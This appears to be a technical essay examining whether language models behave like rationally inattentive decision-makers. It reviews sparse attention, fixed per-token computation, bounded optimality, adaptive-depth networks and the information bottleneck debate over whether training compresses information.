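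DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the dense attention of an existing model. The engineers added up the attention weights across heads and adjusted the indexer to minimise the KL divergence between those weights and a softmax of its scores. After 1,000 steps, they switched on the selection and trained the whole system for another 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens. In this second stage, the indexer still learned only by imitation, and errors in predicting text changed only the rest of the model. *LatentIndex* (2026) separates the training of its indexers in the same way, with no signal from prediction errors passing back through the top-k step.

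So the indexer gets no direct feedback on whether a token it dropped would have improved the answer. It gets only indirect feedback, by copying the attention weights that the rest of the model learns because they help it predict. But a token can have a large weight and contribute almost nothing, as attention sinks do.

Choosing what to ignore also takes computation. Gabaix's decision-maker knows how important each variable is before choosing how much attention to give it, but DeepSeek's indexer has to score every earlier token in order to ignore most of them. Its work therefore still grows with the square of the text's length, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that it repeats the scoring in every layer. The method saves computation by reducing the work in each comparison. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the indexer becomes the bottleneck instead of the attention step.

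DeepSeek's next generation of models compresses the text before selecting from it. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each group of neighbouring tokens is stored as a single entry, and each query reads a fixed number of entries plus a small window of recent text. *StreamIndex* reports four tokens per entry and either 512 or 1,024 entries per query. At the lower setting, the entries a query reads cover 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 layers of the smaller V4 model select this way, while 20 others read a store compressed 128 to 1. Compressing everything at a fixed ratio resembles the blurred signal of fixed quality in Gabaix's noise example, because the ratio doesn't depend on what the facts are worth.

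### Selecting whole blocks

Chips work faster on neighbouring tokens, so some methods keep or drop whole blocks of, for example, 64 tokens. They usually score each block by taking the dot product of the query with a summary of the block's keys, often their average. An average can hide one important token among many unimportant ones. Suppose one block has a token that would score 8 and 63 that would score 0, while every token in another block would score 0.5. The averages are 0.125 and 0.5, so the method ranks the second block higher.

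*Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, which gives 8.0 for the first block and 4.7 for the second. The method also searches from large blocks down to small ones, discarding most of the text without examining it closely. At the coarser levels it still relies on averages, so it can miss the important token. The search avoids scoring every block for every query, which would take a quadratic amount of computation, but the designers still fix the size and number of blocks.

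*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of blocks vary from query to query. It applies entmax to the block scores and keeps every block with a weight above zero. The block weights then become the reference distribution for an ordinary softmax over individual tokens. A block with a reference share of zero drops out, just as an action with an overall frequency P(a) of zero drops out of Matějka and McKay's rule. Unlike P(a), this reference comes from the scores for the current query alone.

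Unlike DeepSeek's indexer, this selection step can be trained on prediction errors, because small changes in a block's score change the output smoothly as long as the block keeps some weight. Training could therefore make the system read more blocks where that improves its predictions. To set the level of sparsity, Huang and colleagues multiply the block scores by a constant. A larger constant leaves fewer blocks, as in the tenfold example, whereas higher stakes in Gabaix's model lead people to consider more factors.

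### Dropping features, and deleting tokens for good

Sparse attention methods can also keep every token and use fewer entries to compare them. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the entries of largest magnitude in each query and key, and computes scores from the entries that both retain. With 16 of 128 entries kept, computing the scores takes, in theory, 1/64 as much arithmetic. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on five standard tests was 38.9%, compared with 39.4% for dense attention. These entries look more like Gabaix's variables than tokens do, but the rule ranks them by magnitude alone, not by how much they affect the model's answer.

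All the methods so far can change their selection for the next query. Eviction deletes a token's stored key and value permanently. A typical rule keeps tokens that have received large weights so far, on the assumption that the model will need them again. The system must decide before it knows the later questions, which makes eviction closer in timing to Gabaix's model, where attention depends on what usually matters. But past weight is a poor guide to a fact that matters only once, late in a task. (An agent that replaces its history with a summary takes a similar risk.)

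### How much accuracy survives

Reported losses from sparse attention range from almost nothing to more than half the score. Several of the tests use RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks such as finding a sentence planted in unrelated material.

| Test | Text kept | Dense score | Sparse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: model with 8 billion parameters, RULER at 16K tokens | About 25% | 85.3 | 83.6 with a variable number of blocks, 78.9 and 55.0 with a fixed number |
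| Tang and colleagues: models with about 2.7 billion parameters, planted facts at 16K tokens | 12.5% | 53.5 | 25.9 to 40.0 |
| Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, harder RULER tasks at 32K tokens | 2% | 60 | 38 |
| Joshi and colleagues: Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, 58 programming tasks | 2% | 77.6 | 75.9 |

Huang and colleagues started from models trained with dense attention and trained them further with each sparse method. The gap between fixed and variable selection was widest on the hardest retrieval task, where the variable method scored 86, the two fixed methods 52 and 12, and dense attention 96. When Huang and colleagues switched their own 8-billion-parameter model back to dense attention for the test, its RULER score rose from 83.6 to 86.7. So the dropped blocks contained useful information, which was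 lost in exchange for speed.

The comparison by Tang and colleagues suggests that ordinary measures of quality can miss this kind of loss. After the first stage of training, on stretches of 4,096 tokens, their sparse model had slightly better perplexity than the dense one (12.1 against 12.3). After further training at 16K tokens, it scored 30.9 on finding planted facts at that length, compared with 53.5 for dense attention. The gap is much smaller when averaged over all lengths from 1K to 16K (62.8 against 66.2), partly because the limit of 32 blocks covers the whole text at 1K and 2K tokens, so nothing has to be dropped. Simple block selection averaged 55.0, but a version of the method that used plain averages instead of the new block score reached 61.7, so the new score may account for little of the improvement.

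DeepSeek reports no substantial loss from its indexer. On one independent long-text test, an experimental release of the new model scored four points higher than its dense predecessor. Such results depend on how good the selection is. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested indexing that uses less computation on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the most extreme setting lowered the score on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, by 29.8 points. A version with additional training by imitation lost 5.2 points.

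The most optimistic results come from Joshi and colleagues, who tested 20 models that had no special training for sparsity. They kept only the tokens with the highest true attention scores. A top-k indexer that imitates those scores could at best match this selection, and a real one would make mistakes. Larger models' scores generally fell less. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters stayed within 3 points of its dense score with 2% of the tokens. Qwen3.5, which mixes attention with layers that maintain a running summary of the text, lost almost nothing at most sizes. Its largest version came close to its dense score on the harder RULER tasks with only four selected tokens plus 64 attention sinks.

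Joshi and colleagues applied the limit only while the model was writing, after it had read the prompt with dense attention, so the tokens it kept could already contain information from those it dropped. In Qwen3.5, the summary layers can also carry this information. The results therefore don't show that the model could do without the other 98% of the text. The programming result is also less precise than it looks. On 58 tasks, the scores correspond to 45 successes with dense attention, 44 with 2% of the tokens and 46 with 20%. When Joshi and colleagues included 12 more tasks on which at least one version had run out of turns, dense attention solved 50 of 70 and both sparse versions solved 47, because the sparse agents got stuck repeating commands slightly more often.

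Small models did much better with a different selection rule. Keeping the top 2% of tokens left the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at about 63% of its dense score, but a method that selected some tokens at random nearly restored that score. One likely reason is that many tokens with small weights matter jointly, and a random sample can represent them, while a strict ranking leaves them all out. Gabaix's decision-maker can also lose a good deal by ignoring many small variables, but only when attending to each one isn't worth the effort. Top-k selection can drop a token because of its rank alone, even if keeping it would be well worth the computation.

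## Why does running a fixed network differ from choosing what to attend to?

Decision-makers in the economic models learn more when the stakes are higher. A dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, can't do this within a single pass, because its design and the length of the text determine how much arithmetic it performs. This is the most direct objection to describing a language model as rationally inattentive.

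### The same arithmetic for every token

*CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model that writes code, explains that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, the same number for a token in a joke as for one in a drug dose.

Attention over the earlier text adds a second term. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives the total for one token as roughly

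2N + 4T × (layers × heads × head size)

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens in the context, and head size is the length of each head's query. If a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of size 128, the second term is less than 2% of the total at 1,000 tokens and overtakes the first at about 53,000. For very long texts it dominates. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that when Llama 3 405B reads a million tokens, the parameters account for 8.1 × 10^17 operations and attention for 4.1 × 10^18.

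Neither term depends on the content of the text. The forward pass does not estimate how much a better answer would be worth or compare that benefit with the processing it would require.

Unlike a standard transformer pass, some decision procedures can stop at different points, so the amount of processing they do varies. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, describe a decision-maker that starts with a prior tendency to act in certain ways and improves on it by evaluating sample actions one at a time. It can stop after any sample. In the simplest version, the information cost, measured as the KL divergence from the prior tendency, corresponds to the number of samples.

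### Three possible choosers

If somebody or something weighs benefits against costs, it could be the designers, the training process or the model while it works.

| Chooser | What it settles | Incentives that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Number of layers, heads and parameters | Expected quality and running costs across all uses |
| Training | Values of the parameters | Average loss or reward over the training data |
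| Model while it works | How much to write, search or read | Whatever the input conveys about the task |

Designers explicitly weigh a model's performance against the resources it uses. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* points out that a larger model can use fewer resources than a smaller one if its attention uses few enough, so the best design depends on how long the texts will be. But designers choose once for all inputs, before anyone knows which ones will contain an important detail such as a drug dose.

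Training adjusts the parameters to reduce average loss. In a dense network of fixed size, every setting of the parameters takes the same number of operations to run, so there is no reason for the usual objective to include a penalty for computation. Training therefore reduces some errors by allowing others. If the network can't represent everything useful in its data, it will tend to be most accurate where accuracy reduces the loss most. An error that is rare in training, or that has little weight in the loss, has little influence on the parameters even if it would be disastrous for a later user.

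The model itself has a choice only across passes, when it can write a longer chain of reasoning or call another tool.

### Rules learned in advance

Cognitive scientists use the term amortised inference for working something out once and reusing the result. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) credits the idea to Gershman and Goodman (2014) and applies it to trained models. It describes the computationally intensive deliberation as happening during training, and the forward pass as a cached approximation of that deliberation. The paper calls this an analogy because the term has a narrower technical meaning in statistics.

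People may rely on similar rules. *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) proposes that people don't know in advance the best way to decide and instead use an approximation learned with limited resources. Binz and Endres trained recurrent networks under such limits to choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Differences among the networks resembled differences among human participants.

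A learned rule can look exactly like a fresh choice as long as the incentives stay the same. In the hazard problem, the best plan at L = 3 misses 28.5% of hazards. Suppose training produces a network that follows this plan, and someone then uses it with a different L. The table compares the network's payoff, after subtracting the information cost, with that of a decision-maker who solves the problem again for each L.

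| Loss L in use | Payoff when choosing anew | Payoff with the rule learned at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The learned rule is too careful at L = 1, where checking isn't worthwhile. At L = 20 it still misses 28.5% of hazards, while the decision-maker who chooses anew misses almost none.

Training can also produce a rule that responds to stakes. If the training data includes both trivial and serious cases, and the text shows which is which, the network may learn to treat them differently. It could then pass a simple test of prediction 1 (higher stakes bring more information use) without comparing any costs when it runs. But it might be responding to a cue such as medical vocabulary. A better test would separate the cue from the stakes, for example by including a trivial medical question and a plainly worded question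 with high stakes. It should also include stakes well outside the range seen in training.

### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality offers a rival description. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would earn a higher average payoff across a given set of environments. In symbols, the best program l maximises

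V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected payoff. The payoff function is external to the agent and defines the problem that the designer must solve. The program doesn't have to represent it.

Their example is a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of these programs has the best expected score under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters, although nobody knows which.

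Bounded optimality differs from finding the best computation for each decision separately, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality. Working out which computations to perform also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. The usual models of rational inattention leave out this difficulty because they assume the decision-maker finds the best way to learn without any computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource rationality, a related approach from cognitive science, puts the cost of thinking into the agent's own utility function. Bounded optimality needs no such term, because the machine's limits determine which programs it can run.

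For a transformer, the architecture plays the part of the machine and the parameters play the part of the program. Bounded optimality and rational inattention then make different predictions:

- Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best program unchanged, whereas a rationally inattentive decision-maker with the same λ buys more information.
- A bounded-optimal program uses any fact that improves its average payoff, however slightly, unless using it displaces something more valuable. A rationally inattentive decision-maker ignores a fact whose benefit is below its price, even with capacity to spare.
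- A larger machine may perform better with the same payoffs, whereas rational inattention predicts a change only if λ falls.

Relative stakes are less useful for distinguishing running a fixed network from choosing what to attend to, because a bounded-optimal program with limited capacity will also favour the kinds of cases where mistakes do the most harm on average.

Trained networks may not be bounded-optimal either. Russell and Subramanian prove that a learned program can come close to the best one, but only for programs built from rules that a learning algorithm can reliably find. Training a large transformer has no such guarantee.

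### Limits of price and limits of ability

Russell and Subramanian's framework can also include a penalty for running time. They consider agents that pick from a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the procedure with the highest expected quality that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty instead, the best program is the procedure with the highest expected quality after subtracting the total penalty.

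A system's choices at a single level of stakes can't show whether it is charged for time or limited in its ability. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and take 1, 3 and 8 seconds. The second is best under a deadline of 5 seconds, and also with no deadline and a charge of 0.05 per second, which gives net values of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.50. If the stakes become ten times as high, the second is still best under the deadline, but with the charge the net values become 5.95, 7.85 and 8.60, so the third is best.

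A network's depth limits its ability to solve problems. Mathur, Doan and colleagues (2025) note in *Change of Thought* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, in a single pass, solve only problems in TC0, the class that circuits can solve with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the input. Generating text step by step removes this limit because each new token brings another pass. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, telling the model that a life depends on the answer won't help it solve the problem in that pass.

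Numerical precision sets another limit. A common 16-bit format can store 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Two internal values that differ by one can therefore become identical, even when the distinction would be useful.

Researchers can look for such limits by varying the size of the network while keeping the data and incentives the same. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) recommends changing network size to study how limited resources shape learned rules, and describes earlier work that reduced the number of hidden units or restricted how much information the parameters could hold. If a larger network uses a fact that a smaller one overlooks, the smaller one may have been unable to use it.

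### The as-if defence

Economists have a reply to the objection about fixed arithmetic. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) argue that modern systems are too complex to analyse as a whole, even when every component is well understood. Economists who model people don't track eye movements or the firing of neurons. They ask only whether people's choices look as if they result from optimal learning, and Caplin and colleagues treat algorithms the same way. They infer a pseudo-cost from an algorithm's behaviour. This pseudo-cost needn't correspond to any resource the algorithm uses, so counting operations can't refute their model.

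The defence is reasonable, but it makes the model easier to fit. Caplin and colleagues point out that capacity-constrained learning, where the set of possible ways to learn is fixed, is a special case of costly learning in which the cost is zero for ways in the set and infinite for all others. A model with an unrestricted pseudo-cost can therefore describe limits of ability as well as learning costs.

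An as-if model becomes useful when it predicts responses to incentives other than those used to fit it. Suppose a network makes the same mistakes at L = 3 as the plan in the hazard problem. With Shannon costs, this implies λ = 1, and the model predicts that the network will catch nearly all hazards at L = 5 and none at L = 1. Researchers could test this by retraining the network with each new loss, or by keeping the parameters fixed and stating the new loss in the input.

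These tests differ in whether they treat the training procedure or the finished network as the chooser. Caplin and colleagues changed the penalties used to train a network that reads chest X-rays, and they describe their work as modelling the choices of the training procedure. They leave open whether the inferred costs track actual computation. Even if training responds to penalties exactly as the economic model predicts, a finished network's output may not depend on the stakes stated in its input, so it may miss the same share of hazards at every value of L. Someone who uses a network without retraining it therefore needs evidence from tests of the finished network.

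### Networks that vary their own computation

Not every network does the same work on every token. The main exceptions are expert routing, early exit and adaptive depth.

With expert routing, a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks which ones process each token. The input therefore affects which parameters are active, but usually not how many. For example, a layer that sends each token to 2 of its 64 equally large experts performs the same amount of expert computation on every token.

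Early exit lets a token skip the remaining layers once the network is confident enough about its prediction. A system that weighed costs and benefits would continue when

stakes × expected reduction in the chance of error > price of another layer

A confidence threshold reflects the chance of error but not how much an error would matter. If the network is equally confident about a drug dose and a punchline, it stops at the same layer for both.

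Russell and Subramanian studied an early relative of this method in a simulated mail sorter. The sorter ran progressively larger neural networks on each postcode, stopping when the next letter arrived rather than when confidence was high enough, and used the best answer available. At the most productive speed, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

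Adaptive-depth models can be trained with a direct penalty on computation. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, Mohammed (2026) added small routers that reduce a layer's effect on individual tokens. The training loss included λ times the average share of each layer's update that the routers let through, so λ here sets a penalty on depth, not on information. In a model trained on Shakespeare, the routers removed 22.8% of layer operations at λ = 0.001 and 50.4% at λ = 0.05, and the loss rose by less than 0.5% in each case. At λ = 0.5, the routers blocked more than 96% of the updates they controlled, and the loss rose by 5.9%.

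But the routers already removed 20.4% at λ = 0, so most of the saving at λ = 0.001 didn't depend on λ. Mohammed's explanation is that some updates are noisy or redundant, so weakening them improves predictions. Entmax drops tokens for a similar reason.

The models had only about 5 million parameters. Every layer still ran during training, so the figures for saved operations measure how much the routers weakened the layers. When Mohammed skipped part of the work at inference, a 22.8% saving by this measure made the model only 2.3% faster.

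Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, used a network that can apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and let it learn how many repetitions each token should get. Their penalty was the KL divergence between the network's distribution over depths and a fixed reference distribution that falls by a factor of b with each repetition. Up to a constant, this equals

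log b × (average number of repetitions) − (entropy of the number of repetitions)

In training, each extra repetition therefore adds a penalty proportional to log b, and the entropy term discourages the network from always using the same depth. The network learned to use more repetitions on harder problems without labels for difficulty. On problems larger than any in training, it used still more computation but failed to solve them. So a network can learn to give harder problems more computation and still be unable to solve them.

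Moosa and colleagues also varied when the network decides how many repetitions to run. One version set the number after a first, shallow reading, relying on fixed features of the input's structure. The other decided after each repetition whether to continue, and followed the progress of the calculation more closely. In their comparisons of depth and task complexity, the second version needed fewer repetitions for the same performance. Training shaped both rules, but the first resembles a rule learned in advance, while the second can use what the network has just computed.

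*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes adaptive computation as a trade-off between saving computation and expressive power, in which the difficulty of the input determines how much computation the network uses. Difficulty is easy to confuse with stakes, but a dose can be easy to read and still matter a great deal. Mohammed first says that one method adds computation at "high-stakes positions" and later that it adds it at hard ones. Developers could weight the training loss by the harm each mistake would cause. A router might then learn to use more computation on serious cases, but it would still be following a rule learned in advance.

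Many designs also keep the amount of computation fixed for practical reasons. *LT2* (2026) explains how a transformer that reuses its layers could stop at a different point for each token, but its own models run a fixed number of loops during pre-training.

### Which computation affects the answer

Even when a network performs every operation, some may hardly affect its answer. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They represented each model as a graph of connections between tokens and layers. Working backwards from the final prediction, they repeatedly added the connection that carried the largest share of the information entering its destination, measured by the size of its vector. They then removed the other connections and compared the resulting prediction with the original.

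About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability. The number needed varied with the input. It tended to be larger when the model was uncertain (average correlation of 0.22 across models) and smaller when the predicted token was common (correlations from −0.45 to −0.22).

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that language models use fewer resources for less demanding inputs, as people seem to. But the models ran the whole network every time, so easier inputs saved no computation. The number of connections an input requires also varies with uncertainty and word frequency, which needn't match the stakes. A rare surname in a joke could require more connections than a common word in a medical warning.

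The figure of 0.1% also makes the computation look sparser than it is. More than 99% of the connections in these graphs belong to attention, while each of the rarer feed-forward connections represents a large calculation. In an example from Kervadec and colleagues, the graph for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million connections, so keeping 0.1% leaves about 5,000. If a fifth of these are feed-forward connections, roughly the share they report at this size, the reduced graph still contains about 1,000 of the full model's 3,200 feed-forward calculations. But their method selects connections by size and doesn't guarantee the smallest set, so another method might find a smaller graph that works equally well.

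## Does training make a network discard information as if it were costly?

Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong predictions but not for using information. If a trained network still discarded useful information, it would be behaving as if information were costly. Researchers have debated since 2015 whether training has this effect, using a theory called the information bottleneck, which is rational inattention with one particular payoff.

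### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the theory around 2000 in *The information bottleneck method*. It concerns an input X, such as a photograph, a target Y, such as the name of the object in it, and a representation T, which is whatever a system computes from X in order to predict Y. The best T minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much T retains of the input, and the second how much it reveals about the target. If we divide by β, reverse the sign and write λ for 1/β, the problem becomes maximising

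I(T;Y) − λ · I(X;T)

To see the connection with economics, let the decision-maker's action be a forecast q that gives a probability to every possible value of Y. When the value y comes true, the payoff is log q(y), known as the logarithmic score. Honest probabilities earn the most on average, so the best forecast after observing T is p(y|T). Its average payoff is −H(Y|T), minus the uncertainty about Y that remains, an identity that *Optimal Equivocation in Secrecy Systems a Special Case of Distortion-based Characterization* (2013) uses in a different setting. Since H(Y|T) equals H(Y) − I(T;Y),

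average payoff − λ · I(X;T) = I(T;Y) − λ · I(X;T) − H(Y)

H(Y) doesn't depend on T, so the same T solves both problems. Information theorists know this result in another form. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the bottleneck as a data compression problem in which logarithmic loss measures the errors.

The choice rules agree as well. At the optimum,

P(t|x) = P(t) · exp(−KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))/λ) / Z(x)

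where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Matějka and McKay's rule, with the KL divergence measuring how much worse the forecast p(y|t) does than the best possible forecast for x. It includes the overall frequency P(t), the term that attention weights lack.

The equivalence holds only for the logarithmic score. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) explains that the standard bottleneck results from choosing this score. The score does not include the loss L from the hazard problem, so a bit of information about a punchline counts as much as a bit about a drug dose.

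### What a price would do

Suppose the input contains two yes-or-no facts, each as random as a coin toss. The first agrees with the target 90% of the time, and the second has nothing to do with it. The best representation then depends on the price as follows:

| Price λ | Bits kept about the first fact | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.37 | 0.92 | 89% |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 82% |
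| 0.64 or more | 0 | 50% |

At any price above zero, the best representation drops the irrelevant second fact entirely. But a network that drops it is weak evidence of a price, because dropping it would lose nothing even if information were free. It would be stronger evidence if a network blurred or dropped the first fact even though it could keep it and predict better.

### Fitting and compression

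Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that the layers of a good network should approach the bottleneck's optimum. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so later layers can't recover information about the target that an earlier one loses. Ideally, the layers would lose only information that is irrelevant to the target.

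Tishby and Zaslavsky argued for compression because training data is limited. A representation can look more informative on n training examples than it really is, and the worst-case error grows with K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit retained doubles K, so the same guarantee requires four times as many examples. They concluded that a network must compress to generalise, meaning to predict well on new inputs. But a worst-case bound can't show that a network retaining more will do badly. The economists' decision-maker doesn't risk being misled by a small sample, because it knows the true probabilities from the start.

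In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that compression occurs even when the training objective doesn't reward it. Their network took 12 binary digits as input and learned to assign one of two labels to each of the 4,096 possible patterns. Its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical.

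Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network from 50 random starting points. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input and ended up very close to the bottleneck's theoretical limit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters using small random samples of the data. Once the errors are small, these adjustments are mostly noise. The researchers argued that this noise erases details that are unnecessary for prediction.

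When the network trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase removed information about the label as well as irrelevant detail. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared this to overfitting, in which a network learns chance features of its training examples. This doesn't look like sensible economizing on information, since the network lost useful information and did worse on new patterns.

### Activation functions and bins

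Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

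In a model with a single hidden unit, a tanh unit's output moves towards −1 or 1 for almost every input as training enlarges the parameters. Nearly all the values then fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values spread over more and more bins.

Saxe and colleagues also found no reliable link between compression and generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed their inputs and still overfitted. Networks without an activation function didn't compress, and generalised well in one setting and badly in another. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every weight update used the whole dataset, so compression didn't depend on random sampling.

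One of their experiments comes closer to the economic question. They trained a network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were noise. The network's total information about the input kept rising, but its information about the 70 noisy inputs grew at first and then shrank, while it was still learning from the other 30. So training can make a network discard information about particular inputs even when there is no overall compression. But the discarded inputs were irrelevant to the task, and using them would have made predictions on new data worse, so training could suppress them even if information had no cost.

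Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found a more basic problem with the measurements. A standard network always computes the same output from the same input. With tanh units, different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different outputs, so in principle we can recover the input from any layer. The true mutual information between the input and a layer is therefore infinite for continuous inputs. For the 4,096 patterns, it stays at 12 bits throughout training. The rise and fall that earlier researchers had plotted came from the bins and disappeared when they were small enough.

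Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, so that nearby values became hard to tell apart. The tanh network then compressed during training and reached 97% accuracy on new data. A version with an extra constraint on its parameters hardly compressed at all, reached 98%, and avoided the late rise in test loss that the unconstrained version showed.

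They traced compression to clustering, in which a network gives similar representations to inputs with the same label. In their smallest example, a single unit had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. During training, its outputs for all four inputs first spread apart, and then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 came back together near one end of the tanh curve. Binning also measures this clustering, so the earlier plots showed a real change in the network's representations, but not a loss of information.

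Clustering gives some support to the economic analogy, because a rationally inattentive decision-maker also treats two states alike when the difference wouldn't change its action. But the decision-maker does this because telling the states apart is costly, whereas a network clusters inputs because its last layer has to give them the same label. The small differences that remain inside a cluster are also still available to later layers, which may amplify them.

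### Unsettled results

Later experiments didn't settle whether compression is common. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated information using bins that adapt to the network's values, and found compression in networks whose activation functions don't level off. The amount varied a good deal between random starting points and increased with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh, an activation function that does level off.

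Researchers can also avoid the measurement problem by studying networks whose units can take only a limited number of values, which lets them compute the information exactly. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) took this approach and, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), found consistent compression only in the output layer. One would expect compression there even if training didn't treat information as costly, because a layer that outputs one of ten digits can't preserve every detail of a photograph.

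The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the results for networks trained on labelled data inconsistent. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) starts from the finding that ReLU networks generalise well without a compression phase.

Even a clear compression phase would not settle whether a network discards information as if it were costly. These researchers varied activation functions, noise and the amount of data. To test for a cost, they would have to vary how much a fact is worth and see whether the network drops it when its value falls below some threshold. An economist could still infer a pseudo-cost from the facts a network fails to use, but that requires evidence about the network's choices.

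### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim for the theory in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, like making an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear. They studied OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

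Conklin and colleagues assigned each of a model's internal vectors to a set of random directions, giving nearby directions larger shares. They then measured how much information this assignment gives about the current token, which they call complexity, and about the next token, which they call expressivity. Optimality is expressivity divided by complexity, and a value of 1 means the model is on their bound.

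The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the output, then lost information about the input as they moved towards the bound. The model with 1 billion parameters also gained information about the output, but then drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress complex data well. If information were costly, however, we might expect the smaller model to discard more of it, since it has less capacity.

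They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Optimality correlated with average performance at 0.52, complexity at −0.38, and expressivity at 0.08, which was not statistically significant. By this measure, better models tended to retain less information about the current token relative to how much they contained about the next one, but they didn't clearly contain more about the next token. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these correlations don't show that compression caused the better scores.

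The title overstates what the measurements can show. A language model's layers are deterministic, so Goldfeld and colleagues' objection still applies. The method measures how the vectors cluster, not how much anyone could recover from them. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't estimate the representations' true entropy, only a quantity useful for comparisons on the same data. They also had to use at most four tokens of context instead of the full text before each token, because longer sequences recur too rarely to count.

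Better models also held proportionally more information about short sequences of tokens and less about single tokens. Part of the apparent loss of information may therefore be a shift from encoding the word itself to encoding the word in context. For example, a vector for "bank" that mostly encodes "river bank" doesn't necessarily hold less information than one that mostly encodes the word alone.

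*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives reasons to expect less compression in these models. Transformer layers add to a position's vector instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve earlier information. It also cites recent findings that even late layers contain very rich information. This is compatible with the results for OLMo2, because a fact can take up a small share of a vector and still be recoverable. For the economic question, this means a model may still retain a fact that it doesn't use in its answer.

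### Networks with an explicit penalty

Designers can also penalize a network for the information it keeps. The best-known method is the variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues published in 2017. For each input, one part of the network (the encoder) computes the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws T from it at random. A second part (the decoder) predicts Y from T. Because T is random, it carries a finite amount of information, which avoids the problem that Goldfeld and colleagues identified.

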